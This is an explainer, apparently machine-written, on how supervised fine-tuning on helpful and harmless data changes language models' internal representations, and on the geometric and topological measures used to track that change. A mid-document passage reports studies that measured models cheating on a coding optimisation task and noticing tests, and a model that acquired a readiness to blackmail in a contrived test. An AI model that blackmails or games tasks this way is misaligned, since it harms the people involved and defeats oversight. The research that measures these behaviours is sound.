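# How Supervised Fine-Tuning for Alignment Changes a Language Model's Internal Representations: Geometric and Topological Evidence

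## What happens inside a language model when it is fine-tuned to be helpful or harmless?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model further on prompts paired with chosen example answers. Developers use it to turn a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests. Much of this training aims to make the model helpful, so that it does what users ask, and harmless, so that it does not assist with crimes or produce abuse. SFT changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it computes. This changes both the model's answers and the long vectors it computes in each layer on the way from a prompt to a word. Researchers call these vectors representations, or hidden states, and have begun to track how fine-tuning moves them, partly in the hope of seeing changes that tests of the answers miss.

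### From a prompt to the next word

When a language model receives the prompt "How do I pick a lock?", a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table turns each token into a vector. In Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, each vector has 1,152 entries and passes through 26 layers (Chopra, 2026, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*). Like most current language models, Gemma is a decoder-only transformer, so each position in the text can draw on earlier positions but not later ones.

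A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so a running sum travels up through the network at every position:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \text{(attention output)} + \text{(feed-forward output)}$$

This running sum is called the residual stream, and a token's hidden state at layer $\ell$ is the value of the sum after that layer.

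Only the last token's position can draw on the whole prompt, so the model uses that token's hidden state to predict what comes next. After the final layer, the model multiplies this hidden state by an output matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, which form the next-token distribution. The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again.

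For the lock question, a first token of "I" may lead to "I can't help with that", while "First" probably leads to instructions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, cites earlier work by Zhao and colleagues that found the first generated token largely determines whether an answer will be safe. This is a good reason to study the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the model generates that token.

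### What one training step changes

SFT minimises the following loss over $N$ pairs of a prompt $x_i$ and a chosen answer $y_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token that the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one that it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The formula has no term for help or harm, so whatever a model learns about either comes from the choice of examples.

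One training step computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch and moves the weights a little way against it, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. All prompts share the same weights, so a step on one prompt $x$ also moves the hidden states of a different prompt $x'$. To first order the shift is

$$\Delta h_\ell(x') \approx -\eta \, \frac{\partial h_\ell(x')}{\partial \theta} \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x, y)$$

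A lesson on a cookery question therefore shifts the vectors for the lock question too. For the predictions themselves, Ren and Sutherland worked out in 2024 how far the influence reaches. In the form that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives for the first token of an answer,

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \approx -\eta \, \mathcal{A}(x') \, \mathcal{K}(x', x) \, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

The rightmost term, $\mathcal{G}$, depends on the gap between the model's prediction and the training answer, and sets the size and direction of the push. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similar the two prompts' gradients are, and so how much of the push carries over from one to the other. $\mathcal{A}$ converts a change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), by one of the same authors, uses a handwritten-digit example to show that $\mathcal{K}$ stays fairly stable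 during training, and a separate example of a "zig-zag" learning path to show how $\mathcal{G}$ gradually changes.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight at each training step. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to selected matrices, changing $W$ to $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with a shared inner dimension $r$. For a square matrix 1,152 wide and $r = 8$, LoRA trains about 18,000 numbers instead of 1.3 million. Chopra used full fine-tuning. Much other work on hidden states uses LoRA because it needs less memory and compute, and results from one method may not apply to the other.

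Two other kinds of training often follow SFT. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference copy of the model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader is often a second model trained on human preferences.

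### The helpful and harmless data

The examples in this line of research come mostly from one dataset, HH-RLHF, which Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two replies at each turn. For the helpful part, they asked for advice or assistance and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply, so the preferred reply in that part is the one they did not pick. The paper describes three batches of data, which total about 118,000 helpful comparisons and 44,000 harmless ones.

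Bai and colleagues came to regret the second procedure. Each conversation continued from the reply the worker had picked, so the harmless dialogues tend to get worse as they go on. The researchers wanted what they called a "hostage negotiator", a model that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, but their data contained hardly any examples of this behavior.

They also collected the comparisons to train a preference model for reinforcement learning, not to provide texts to copy. SFT on HH-RLHF instead discards the rejected answers and trains the model to reproduce the preferred ones, even though the label only means that an answer was better than the alternative.

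In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) annotated about 4,200 of the preferred answers from the harmless part by hand, judging each on its own. Only 11.8% declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, by producing nonsense, repeating the question or asking for more information. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were preferred only because the other reply was worse.

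Automatic audits find fewer harmful answers among the preferred ones than human annotators did. *SEAL* (2024), which covers 160,800 pairs from the whole dataset, rates 94% of preferred answers harmless. Most of those pairs come from the helpful part, which explains only some of the gap. If 43.7% of the preferred answers in the harmless part were harmful, they alone would make up roughly 11% of all preferred answers, about twice what *SEAL* finds. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a filter built on GPT-4o-mini marked 6.6% of preferred answers unsafe in a set of 49,388 HH-RLHF pairs. The human annotators evidently applied a stricter or different standard.

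*SEAL* reports that refusals make up 4.8% of both preferred and rejected answers. A model that learns to imitate the harmless part of HH-RLHF trains on some refusals, many evasions and a fair amount of bad advice, so it is unlikely to end up refusing most harmful requests.

### One recipe, three sets of examples

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) is the study that looks most directly at hidden states under these conditions. Persistent homology is a way of recording the shape of a cloud of points. The researchers fine-tuned four models on the preferred answers from the helpful part, the harmless part, or a mixture. They call these three "alignment objectives", but "data conditions" is more exact because the runs differed only in their examples, with the same loss, learning rate and other settings throughout.

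Three of the models were base models: TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B and Mistral-7B. The fourth, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini with 3.8 billion parameters, had already gone through instruction tuning. Further training can strengthen or weaken habits that an instruction-tuned model already has, such as refusal, whereas a base model has to learn them. (Chopra uses "base model" differently, to mean the starting point of an experiment, which was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B.) Because the set includes only one instruction-tuned model, and no base version of it, a result found only in Phi-3 could come from instruction tuning or from something else about Phi-3.

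All runs used LoRA with $r = 8$ on the attention matrices and batches of 32 examples. The two smallest models trained for 300 steps on 3,000 examples, about three passes through the data, and the two larger models trained for 400 steps on 6,000 examples. The researchers saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. They ran each checkpoint on the same 250 helpful, 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts, and stored the last token's hidden state at five evenly spaced layers. The training runs were tiny by commercial standards, and the whole study ran on one Apple workstation.

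### Why supervised fine-tuning matters now

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported evidence in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* that SFT, rather than the reinforcement learning that follows it, drives the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and gave them only SFT, using Gemini's usual mixture of examples. It then compared them with the production versions, which had received the full training.

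The SFT-only and production models scored much alike across several kinds of test, though the team had expected otherwise. The team gave the models alignment dilemmas and recorded how often they made the wrong decision and how often they seemed aware of being tested. It also measured unsafe answers to harmful prompts and refusals of prompts that only looked harmful. In a coding environment, it counted how often the models cheated on an optimisation task. It then ran 50,000 anonymised user prompts and used automatic raters to look for unwanted behaviour in the models' reasoning and replies. The team warned against extending the result to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

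The design isolates what the later stages add but cannot separate SFT from pretraining, and the team credits the two jointly. One reader of Google DeepMind's post asked for the missing scores of the pretrained models without SFT. Another suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak, which would produce the same pattern.

In its next report, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, the Google DeepMind team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 fixed prompts and varied only which model had written the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had written them, Flash picked up two of that model's quirks, a tendency to doubt that the year was 2026 and a readiness to blackmail in a contrived test. It mostly did not pick them up from the prompts' original answers, which other companies' models had written. As in the HH-RLHF experiments, the difference came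 from the answers, not the prompts or the kind of training. But the model that writes SFT answers has often been through reinforcement learning itself, so some of what SFT teaches may originally come from reinforcement learning.

Research on open models supports this, with exceptions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed the stances that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on topics such as immigration and abortion. SFT largely set those stances, and later preference training on a standard dataset usually changed them less, though one preference algorithm raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 percentage points. The researchers traced the generally weak effect to the data. The preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values, so the models could learn little from the difference between them. When the researchers built pairs with a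 clear contrast in values, preference training reshaped the stances.

A later training stage can undo what SFT has put in place. The research institute Ai2 (2026) described how the interpretability company Goodfire examined Ai2's open model Olmo 3 and found that preference training had made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one declined. In Gemini, at least as of mid-2026, the later stage seems to have preserved most of what SFT put in place.

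### When the answers and the vectors disagree

A behavioural score, such as the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses, does not always show how much SFT has changed the model internally. In the three base models that Malhotra and colleagues studied, this refusal rate stayed at about 2–3% throughout training in every data condition, while the arrangement of the hidden states changed substantially. In Phi-3, the same recipe brought the rate to between 8% and 40%, depending on the data.

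The flat refusal rate is not very surprising, because the training answers contained few refusals to imitate. The test also used 60 prompts, so a rate of 2–3% is only one or two refusals. A refusal rate can also miss large changes in a model. If the probability of opening with a refusal rises from 1% to 20%, a model that always picks the most likely token may still never refuse. Using a finer measure, Malhotra and colleagues found that their models' next-token distributions did shift during training. The models' behaviour had therefore changed to some degree along with their hidden states, although the refusal rate did not show it.

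Behaviour might also change while the hidden states seem to stay put. Chopra trained the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples from a dataset for teaching refusal of harmful requests. Afterwards, the hidden states at three layers pointed in almost the same direction as before, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. What the model writes could still change a lot despite this high similarity. Leaving aside a rescaling step before the output matrix, the choice between two candidate tokens $a$ and $b$ depends on the difference of their logits, $(u_a - u_b) \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final hidden state and $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the tokens' rows in the output matrix. When the two logits are nearly equal, a very small shift of $h$ along $u_a - u_b$ can change "First" to "I", while a shift many times larger at right angles to it doesn't affect the choice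 between them.

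## How is a change in representation geometry measured?

Running the same prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning gives two clouds of hidden states at each layer, with one point per prompt. For Gemma 3 1B and 250 prompts, each cloud has 250 points in 1,152 dimensions. People can't inspect these clouds directly, so each study summarizes them with a few numbers, and every summary loses some information. In the formulas below, $h_i$ is the hidden state for prompt $i$ before fine-tuning, $h_i'$ is the hidden state for the same prompt after fine-tuning, and $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the corresponding averages over all $n$ prompts.

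### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity measures the angle between a prompt's old and new hidden states:

$$\cos(h_i, h_i') = \frac{h_i \cdot h_i'}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_i'\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two hidden states $h_i$ and $h_i'$ equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It does not depend on their lengths, so it would still be 1 if every $h_i'$ were twice $h_i$. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026), which compares models pretrained in different ways, therefore also reports the Euclidean distance $\|h_i' - h_i\|$.

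A bigger problem is that a large entry shared by both vectors can hide a change in the smaller ones. Let $h = (10, 1, 0)$ and $h' = (10, 0, 1)$. The dot product is 100 and each vector has length $\sqrt{101}$, so the cosine is $100/101$, or about 0.99. But if we drop the first entry, the remaining vector turns 90 degrees, from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$.

Real hidden states do share a large component. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, cite earlier evidence that two random states from the same layer often have a cosine above 0.5. A component that is the same for every prompt can't be used to tell prompts apart. Subtracting the average state from each cloud before taking the cosine can remove it, and *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) does this. In the example, this centred cosine is 0 if every prompt has the 10 and the small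 parts average to zero.

Even without a shared component, a cosine near 1 can accompany a noticeable change. Two vectors of equal length with cosine $c$ lie $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ times that length apart. Chopra reports a cosine of at least 0.98 after refusal training, so a hidden state could have moved by up to a fifth of its length.

### Centroid, variance and pairwise distance

Three simpler statistics describe where a cloud sits and how far it spreads:

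$$\text{centroid drift} = \|\mu' - \mu\| \qquad \text{total variance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|h_i - \mu\|^2$$

$$\text{mean pairwise distance} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\|h_i - h_j\|$$

Malhotra and colleagues computed all three as controls for their topological measures. Centroid drift detects any movement the prompts share. But if half the prompts move one way and half the opposite way, the centroid can stay where it was.

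Total variance and mean pairwise distance both show whether the cloud of representations has grown or shrunk, and they are largely redundant. The mean *squared* distance between pairs is $2n/(n-1)$ times the total variance, and using unsquared distances differs only in giving outlying points less weight.

None of these statistics depends on which prompt has which representation. If fine-tuning swapped the representations of 100 harmful prompts with those of 100 benign ones, all three would stay the same.

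### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does keep track. It starts by subtracting the average state from each cloud. It then builds an $n \times n$ table for each cloud, called a Gram matrix, whose entry $K_{ij} = (h_i - \mu)\cdot(h_j - \mu)$ says how similar the states for prompts $i$ and $j$ are. CKA is the cosine between the old table and the new one:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} K'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}'^2}}$$

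This linear version of CKA, which almost everyone uses, ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating a whole cloud leaves its table unchanged, and stretching the cloud equally in all directions multiplies every entry by the same factor, so neither changes the CKA score.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks, including separately trained ones, whose axes have no reason to line up. They deliberately stopped short of ignoring every invertible linear map. When a cloud has more dimensions than points, such maps can turn almost any cloud into any other, and a measure that ignored them could not tell the clouds apart. (Mitra and Kumar describe CKA as ignoring these maps, which is a mistake.)

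Ignoring rotation is harder to justify when comparing two checkpoints of the same model. The model's predictions depend on the direction of the final hidden state relative to the output matrix, and LoRA training on the attention matrices does not change the output matrix. If fine-tuning rotated the final hidden states, the predictions would change but CKA would stay at 1.

CKA also responds weakly to small changes. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) shows that the terms proportional to the size of a change cancel out, so halving a small change cuts the drop in CKA to about a quarter. *AttnDiff* (2026), a paper on recognising models derived from other models, gives the bound $1 - \text{CKA} \le 2\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the relative change in the Gram matrix. For one model made by merging others with Llama-2-7B, $\varepsilon$ was 0.056 and CKA was 0.9992. To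 make differences between CKA values near 1 visible, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) applies the arccosine or tangent function to them.

Usama and Chang's experiments show that CKA can stay high even when hidden states differ in detectable ways. They ran 17 instruction-tuned models with and without various system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message). Safety instructions lowered CKA below 0.95 in only about 7% of layers on average, compared with 50% for persona instructions. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states, could identify the category of system prompt at every layer.

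They also found that an instruction removing all restrictions gave almost the same layer-by-layer CKA profile as the safety instructions, with a correlation of 0.997. CKA measures how much the arrangement of the representations changed, and two changes in opposite directions can lower it by the same amount. The similar profiles therefore can't establish their conclusion that the two kinds of instruction engage near-identical computational pathways.

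### How many dimensions the cloud uses

A cloud in a 1,152-dimensional space may vary along only a few directions. Effective rank estimates how many. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular axes along which the centred cloud varies most, and $p_j$ is the share of the total variance on axis $j$. Then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big)$$

With two axes and shares of (0.5, 0.5), the entropy is 0.693 and the effective rank is 2. With shares of (0.9, 0.1), the entropy is 0.325 and the effective rank is about 1.38. The second cloud still extends in two directions, but much less in one than in the other, so its effective rank is lower. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) calls effective rank RankMe.

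Centring also affects effective rank. Suppose every state has a 10 in its first entry and varies with variance 1 along two other axes. The centred cloud has an effective rank of 2. Without centring, the shares become $100/102$, $1/102$ and $1/102$, and the effective rank falls to about 1.1. Li and colleagues assume centred states. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes centring for CKA but not for effective rank. It also plots effective ranks of around 0.05. The formula's minimum is 1, so these values have presumably been rescaled. Absolute values from different papers are therefore hard to compare. The number of prompts also limits effective rank, since 250 centred points can't have an effective rank above 249.

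Li and colleagues also measure eigenvalue decay. They sort the variances along the principal axes from largest to smallest and fit a power law, $\lambda_j \propto j^{-\alpha}$. The tenth axis has a tenth of the variance of the first when $\alpha = 1$, and a hundredth when $\alpha = 2$. A larger $\alpha$ therefore means that the variance is concentrated in fewer axes. Unlike effective rank, $\alpha$ does not depend on the width of the model, but it summarises the cloud well only if the variances follow a power law.

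Both measures count straight axes, so they overestimate the dimension of curved shapes. For example, a rolled-up sheet of paper extends in three dimensions, but its surface is two-dimensional. Local intrinsic dimension is meant to capture the lower number. The TwoNN estimator calculates it from each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, $r_1$ and $r_2$. If the points are spread evenly at that scale in $D$ dimensions, the fraction of points with $r_2/r_1 > x$ is $x^{-D}$. The second neighbour is therefore more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points in two dimensions, but for only about one point in a thousand in ten dimensions.

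*Less is More* (2025) applies TwoNN separately to the neighbourhood of each token's hidden state and averages the results. It first removes duplicate points, which would distort the estimate. The estimate depends on how many neighbours it includes, and it does not measure how distant parts of the cloud relate to each other.

### Drift along a chosen direction

The measures so far treat a movement that affects behaviour like any other movement of the same size. Projection instead asks how far the states moved along one direction of interest, a vector $v$ of length 1:

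$$\text{projected drift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i' - h_i)\cdot v$$

In the three-dimensional example, the state moves by $(0, -1, 1)$, a distance of about 1.41. Projecting this change onto $(0, -1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives the whole distance, while projecting it onto $(1, 0, 0)$ gives zero, so the result depends on the choice of $v$. For the final hidden state, a natural choice is the direction of $u_a - u_b$, because the state's component along it determines which of two candidate tokens is more likely. Another is the refusal direction, which separates requests a model refuses from those it answers. But a direction found in the original model may not play the same role after fine-tuning.

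The drift's projection onto $v$ needs a baseline for comparison. In 1,152 dimensions, a random direction captures on average $1/1152$ of the squared length of any given movement, or about 3% of its length. A much larger share suggests that the drift is preferentially along $v$, but doesn't prove it, because both may lie largely along the few directions in which all the model's hidden states vary most. Random directions drawn from that same uneven distribution are a fairer baseline.

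### Why two papers can disagree about the same model

The table shows which changes each measure can register, assuming that effective rank uses centred states.

| Measure | Every state rotates | Every state shifts by the same vector | Every state doubles in length | Two prompts swap states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Centred cosine | yes | no | no | yes |
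| Centroid drift | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Total variance, mean pairwise distance | no | no | yes | no |
| CKA | no | no | no | yes |
| Effective rank, eigenvalue decay, local intrinsic dimension | no | no | no | no |
| Average drift along a fixed direction | yes | yes | yes | no |

If fine-tuning rotated every hidden state by 90 degrees in the same way, researchers using cosine similarity would get 0 and conclude that the representations had changed completely, while those using CKA would get 1 and conclude that nothing had changed.

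Cosine similarity can also stay high while CKA falls. Suppose each state is the sum of a part of length 10 that all prompts share and a part of length 1 that differs from prompt to prompt, and fine-tuning replaces every small part with an unrelated one. The cosine similarity between a prompt's states before and after fine-tuning is still about 0.99. CKA removes the shared part before comparing the states, so with enough prompts it falls to nearly 0.

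Such reversals also occur in real models. Mitra and Kumar tested whether code models process other programming languages through something like Python. In CodeLlama-7B, Python looked like a hub close to the other languages under cosine similarity, but like an outlier under CKA. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt also report that popular measures disagree on whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

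### How reliable is CKA?

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) make the most damaging criticism of CKA in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They proved that moving part of a cloud of points far enough in one direction drives CKA towards a limit that is usually low, even if nothing else changes. In one test, they drew 10,000 points from each of two separate cubes in 1,000 dimensions and slid one group away from the other. CKA soon fell below 0.2, although every distance within each group stayed the same. In an image classifier, shifting the states for one class brought CKA close to 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and shifted states with over 90% accuracy. Moving one point out of 10,000 a long way could also lower CKA drastically.

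Davari and colleagues then trained the classifier to produce chosen CKA values between its layers. Its accuracy barely changed, falling from 85.9% to 85.4% when they minimised the values. They also produced layer-by-layer charts of CKA values that resembled a Christmas tree and a goblin.

Davari and colleagues did not intend to discredit CKA, and they note that these problems may never arise in many applications. The problems may well arise in safety training, because a model could plausibly learn refusal by pushing harmful prompts away from the rest. One displaced group, or one outlier, can produce a low CKA, so *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* goes too far in treating a low score as "definitive evidence" that the relations among samples have fundamentally altered. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures, such as Procrustes distance, which rotates one cloud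 of points to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch.

Small samples, by contrast, inflate CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximate formula for the CKA of two unrelated random point clouds. When both clouds have $N$ points in $P$ dimensions, it reduces to $P/(P+N+1)$. With 250 prompts, that is 0.82 for Gemma's 1,152 dimensions and 0.94 for the 4,096 dimensions of a typical 7-billion-parameter model. Real hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, so their bias should be smaller, but a CKA of 0.9 from a few hundred prompts is still weaker evidence of similarity than it seems.

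Murphy and colleagues recommend a debiased version of CKA and a control that shuffles the order of the samples in one cloud. When they compared image networks with brain recordings, shuffling hardly lowered the ordinary CKA score, but the debiased score correctly fell to zero. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations can also make CKA too low.

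### When a few coordinates are very large

Some models contain values much more extreme than the shared 10 in the worked example. *LastOPD* (2026) averaged the absolute value of each coordinate over layers and tokens in five models, and the largest average was 32 to 83 times the median. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found single values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with a maximum of 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. In layers with such extremes, one or two principal axes can account for 50–90% of the variance. Euclidean distance, total variance, effective rank and CKA then mostly reflect those axes, and cosine similarity mostly reflects the large coordinates.

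A small study, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026), found that averaging hidden states over all tokens gave a cosine of about 1.000 for nearly any pair of words, even random ones. A single token near the start of the text caused this, and leaving out the first position fixed it. CKA was also unexpectedly low between the middle layers of two trained models, at about 0.014, compared with about 0.81 between untrained copies with random weights. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to large coordinates in the trained models. But the comparison used only a few dozen words, so the small-sample bias could account for much of the untrained pair's high score.

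One remedy is to remove the coordinates that cause the problem. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five with the highest variance before computing CKA, and *LastOPD* repeats its CKA analysis without the largest 1%. Cárdenas Piepereit instead checks whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in both point clouds. As expected, the trained pair scored higher on this measure (0.18–0.30) than the untrained pair (0.05–0.06).

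Measuring only the dominant directions can miss the ones a model needs for a task. Li and colleagues tested OLMo-2-7B on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, after removing the top ten principal directions from its representations. These directions dominate most measures, yet removing them lowered accuracy only from 97.0% to 96.6%. Keeping only those ten lowered it to 15.5%. Large values can still matter to the model, however. When Cárdenas Piepereit replaced the large state at the first position, text generation broke down.

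### Which token, which layer, which prompts

Malhotra and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, use the last token's hidden state. Zhao and colleagues average over all the tokens in a text. Averaging preserves whatever the tokens share and cancels much of what distinguishes them, so it makes long texts look alike. Mitra and Kumar model each token's state as a shared vector plus independent noise. For two unrelated texts of $m$ tokens each, the expected cosine is then roughly

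$$\frac{1}{1 + \rho/m}$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio of noise to shared component, both squared. With $\rho = 1$, the cosine is 0.5 for single tokens, 0.91 for ten-token texts and 0.99 for hundred-token texts, though the content is equally unrelated in each case. Across four code models, differences in length alone explained 52–75% of the variation in how close Python seemed to other languages. Comparing a prompt with itself before and after fine-tuning avoids differences in length, but long prompts may still look more stable than short ones.

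Averaging can also dilute a change that is strongest at the last token. When Malhotra and colleagues pooled the last 16 tokens, the differences between their helpful, harmless and mixed runs became much weaker. Researchers who averaged over tokens might have concluded that the choice of data made little difference.

The choice of layer affects both the geometry and how reliably it can be measured. In Llama-3-8B, the largest values in the hidden states grow gradually with depth, so the same Euclidean drift may be a smaller relative change in a late layer than in an early one. Dividing the drift by the typical length of a hidden state makes layers easier to compare. Other models have their largest values in the middle layers, where variance-based measures are least reliable. Most of Malhotra and colleagues' main results come from the fourth of their five layers and from harmful prompts only.

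The choice of prompts can determine whether a study detects any change. *Less is More* describes an experiment that fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, on a collection of dialogues called MultiWOZ. The average local dimension shifted by 1.19 standard deviations on MultiWOZ dialogues held out from training, but by only about 0.1 on Wikipedia and Reddit texts.

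## What does persistent homology add to ordinary geometric measures?

Several ordinary geometric measures barely distinguish a ring of points from four clusters. If 120 points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 slide along it into four tight clusters of 30, at the top, bottom, left and right, the centroid doesn't move, the total variance stays at 1 and the effective rank stays at 2. The mean pairwise distance falls only from 1.28 to 1.22. Mathematicians developed persistent homology to detect such differences in shape. It records the clusters and holes in a cloud of points, and the distances at which they appear and disappear.

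### From points to bars

To build the Vietoris–Rips complex at scale $\varepsilon$, we draw an edge between every two points that lie at most $\varepsilon$ apart, then fill in the triangle between any three points that are all connected to one another. Four mutually connected points also give a solid tetrahedron, and so on, but these matter only for higher-dimensional holes. As $\varepsilon$ grows from zero, edges and triangles appear and never disappear, so each complex contains all the earlier ones. Persistent homology goes through all distances, so nobody has to decide which one counts as close.

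Studies of language models mostly follow two kinds of feature. H0 tracks connected components. At $\varepsilon = 0$ every point is its own component, and whenever an edge links two components, one of them "dies". H1 tracks loops, which are closed chains of edges around a hole. A loop is born when an edge closes the chain, and it dies when triangles have filled the hole. At any scale,

$$\text{loops} = \text{edges} - \text{points} + \text{components} - f$$

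where $f$ is the number of independent loops that triangles have filled.

For example, the four corners of a unit square stay separate until $\varepsilon = 1$, when all four sides appear at once. Four components become one, so three die at 1. The last never dies, and researchers usually leave it out. The sides also form a loop, since $4 - 4 + 1 - 0 = 1$. At $\varepsilon = \sqrt{2}$, or about 1.414, the two diagonals appear. The six edges make three independent loops, but the triangles now fill all three.

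Stretching the square about its centre gives a 1 by 2 rectangle. The short sides appear at scale 1 and link the points into two pairs. The long sides appear at scale 2, joining the pairs and closing the loop. The diagonals appear at scale $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.236, and let triangles fill the loop.

| | Unit square | 1 by 2 rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| Finite H0 bars end at | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
| H1 bar | 1 to 1.414 | 2 to 2.236 |
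| H0 persistence entropy (explained below) | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Total variance | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 1.14 | 1.75 |

A barcode shows each feature as a bar that runs from its birth to its death. A persistence diagram shows the same information as a scatter plot, with birth on the horizontal axis and death on the vertical. Features with short bars lie close to the diagonal, and analysts usually treat them as noise.

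Centroid drift is zero in this example, but total variance and mean pairwise distance both change with the stretching. The ring and the clusters are a better example of what the bars can add. The ring has 119 finite H0 bars, all of length 0.05, and a loop that lasts from 0.05 to 1.73. The clusters have 116 H0 bars near zero, three of length 1.41, and a loop that lasts from 1.41 to 2. The three long H0 bars show that there are four clusters, and the ring's loop lasts almost three times as long as the clusters' loop.

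Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, point out that computing only H0 amounts to single-linkage clustering, an old technique that repeatedly merges the two closest groups. *On the effectiveness of persistent homology* (2022) shows that the bars, besides reflecting clusters and holes, can reveal curvature and convexity, at least for synthetic clouds in two or three dimensions.

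Persistent homology uses only the distances between points, so rotating or shifting a cloud, or swapping two prompts' hidden states, leaves the barcode unchanged. Doubling every state doubles the length of every bar. In these respects persistent homology behaves like total variance, and unlike CKA it does not depend on which hidden state belongs to which prompt.

### From bars to numbers

To compare hundreds of barcodes, researchers reduce each to a few numbers. One is persistence entropy. If bar $i$ has length $\ell_i$, then

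$$\text{persistence entropy} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\ell_i}{\sum_j \ell_j}$$

Persistence entropy has the same form as the logarithm of effective rank, with bar lengths in place of variances. The square's three equal H0 bars give $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The rectangle's bars make up 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 of the total length, which gives 1.04. The ring's entropy is $\ln 119$, or 4.78, while that of very tight clusters is close to 1.10, because all but three bars have almost no length. Multiplying all the bars by the same factor doesn't change the entropy, so it measures how even the bar lengths are, not the size of the cloud.

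A second kind of number compares two diagrams directly. The order-2 Wasserstein distance pairs the points of one diagram with those of the other as cheaply as possible:

$$W_2(D, D') = \Big(\min_{\eta} \sum_x \|x - \eta(x)\|^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

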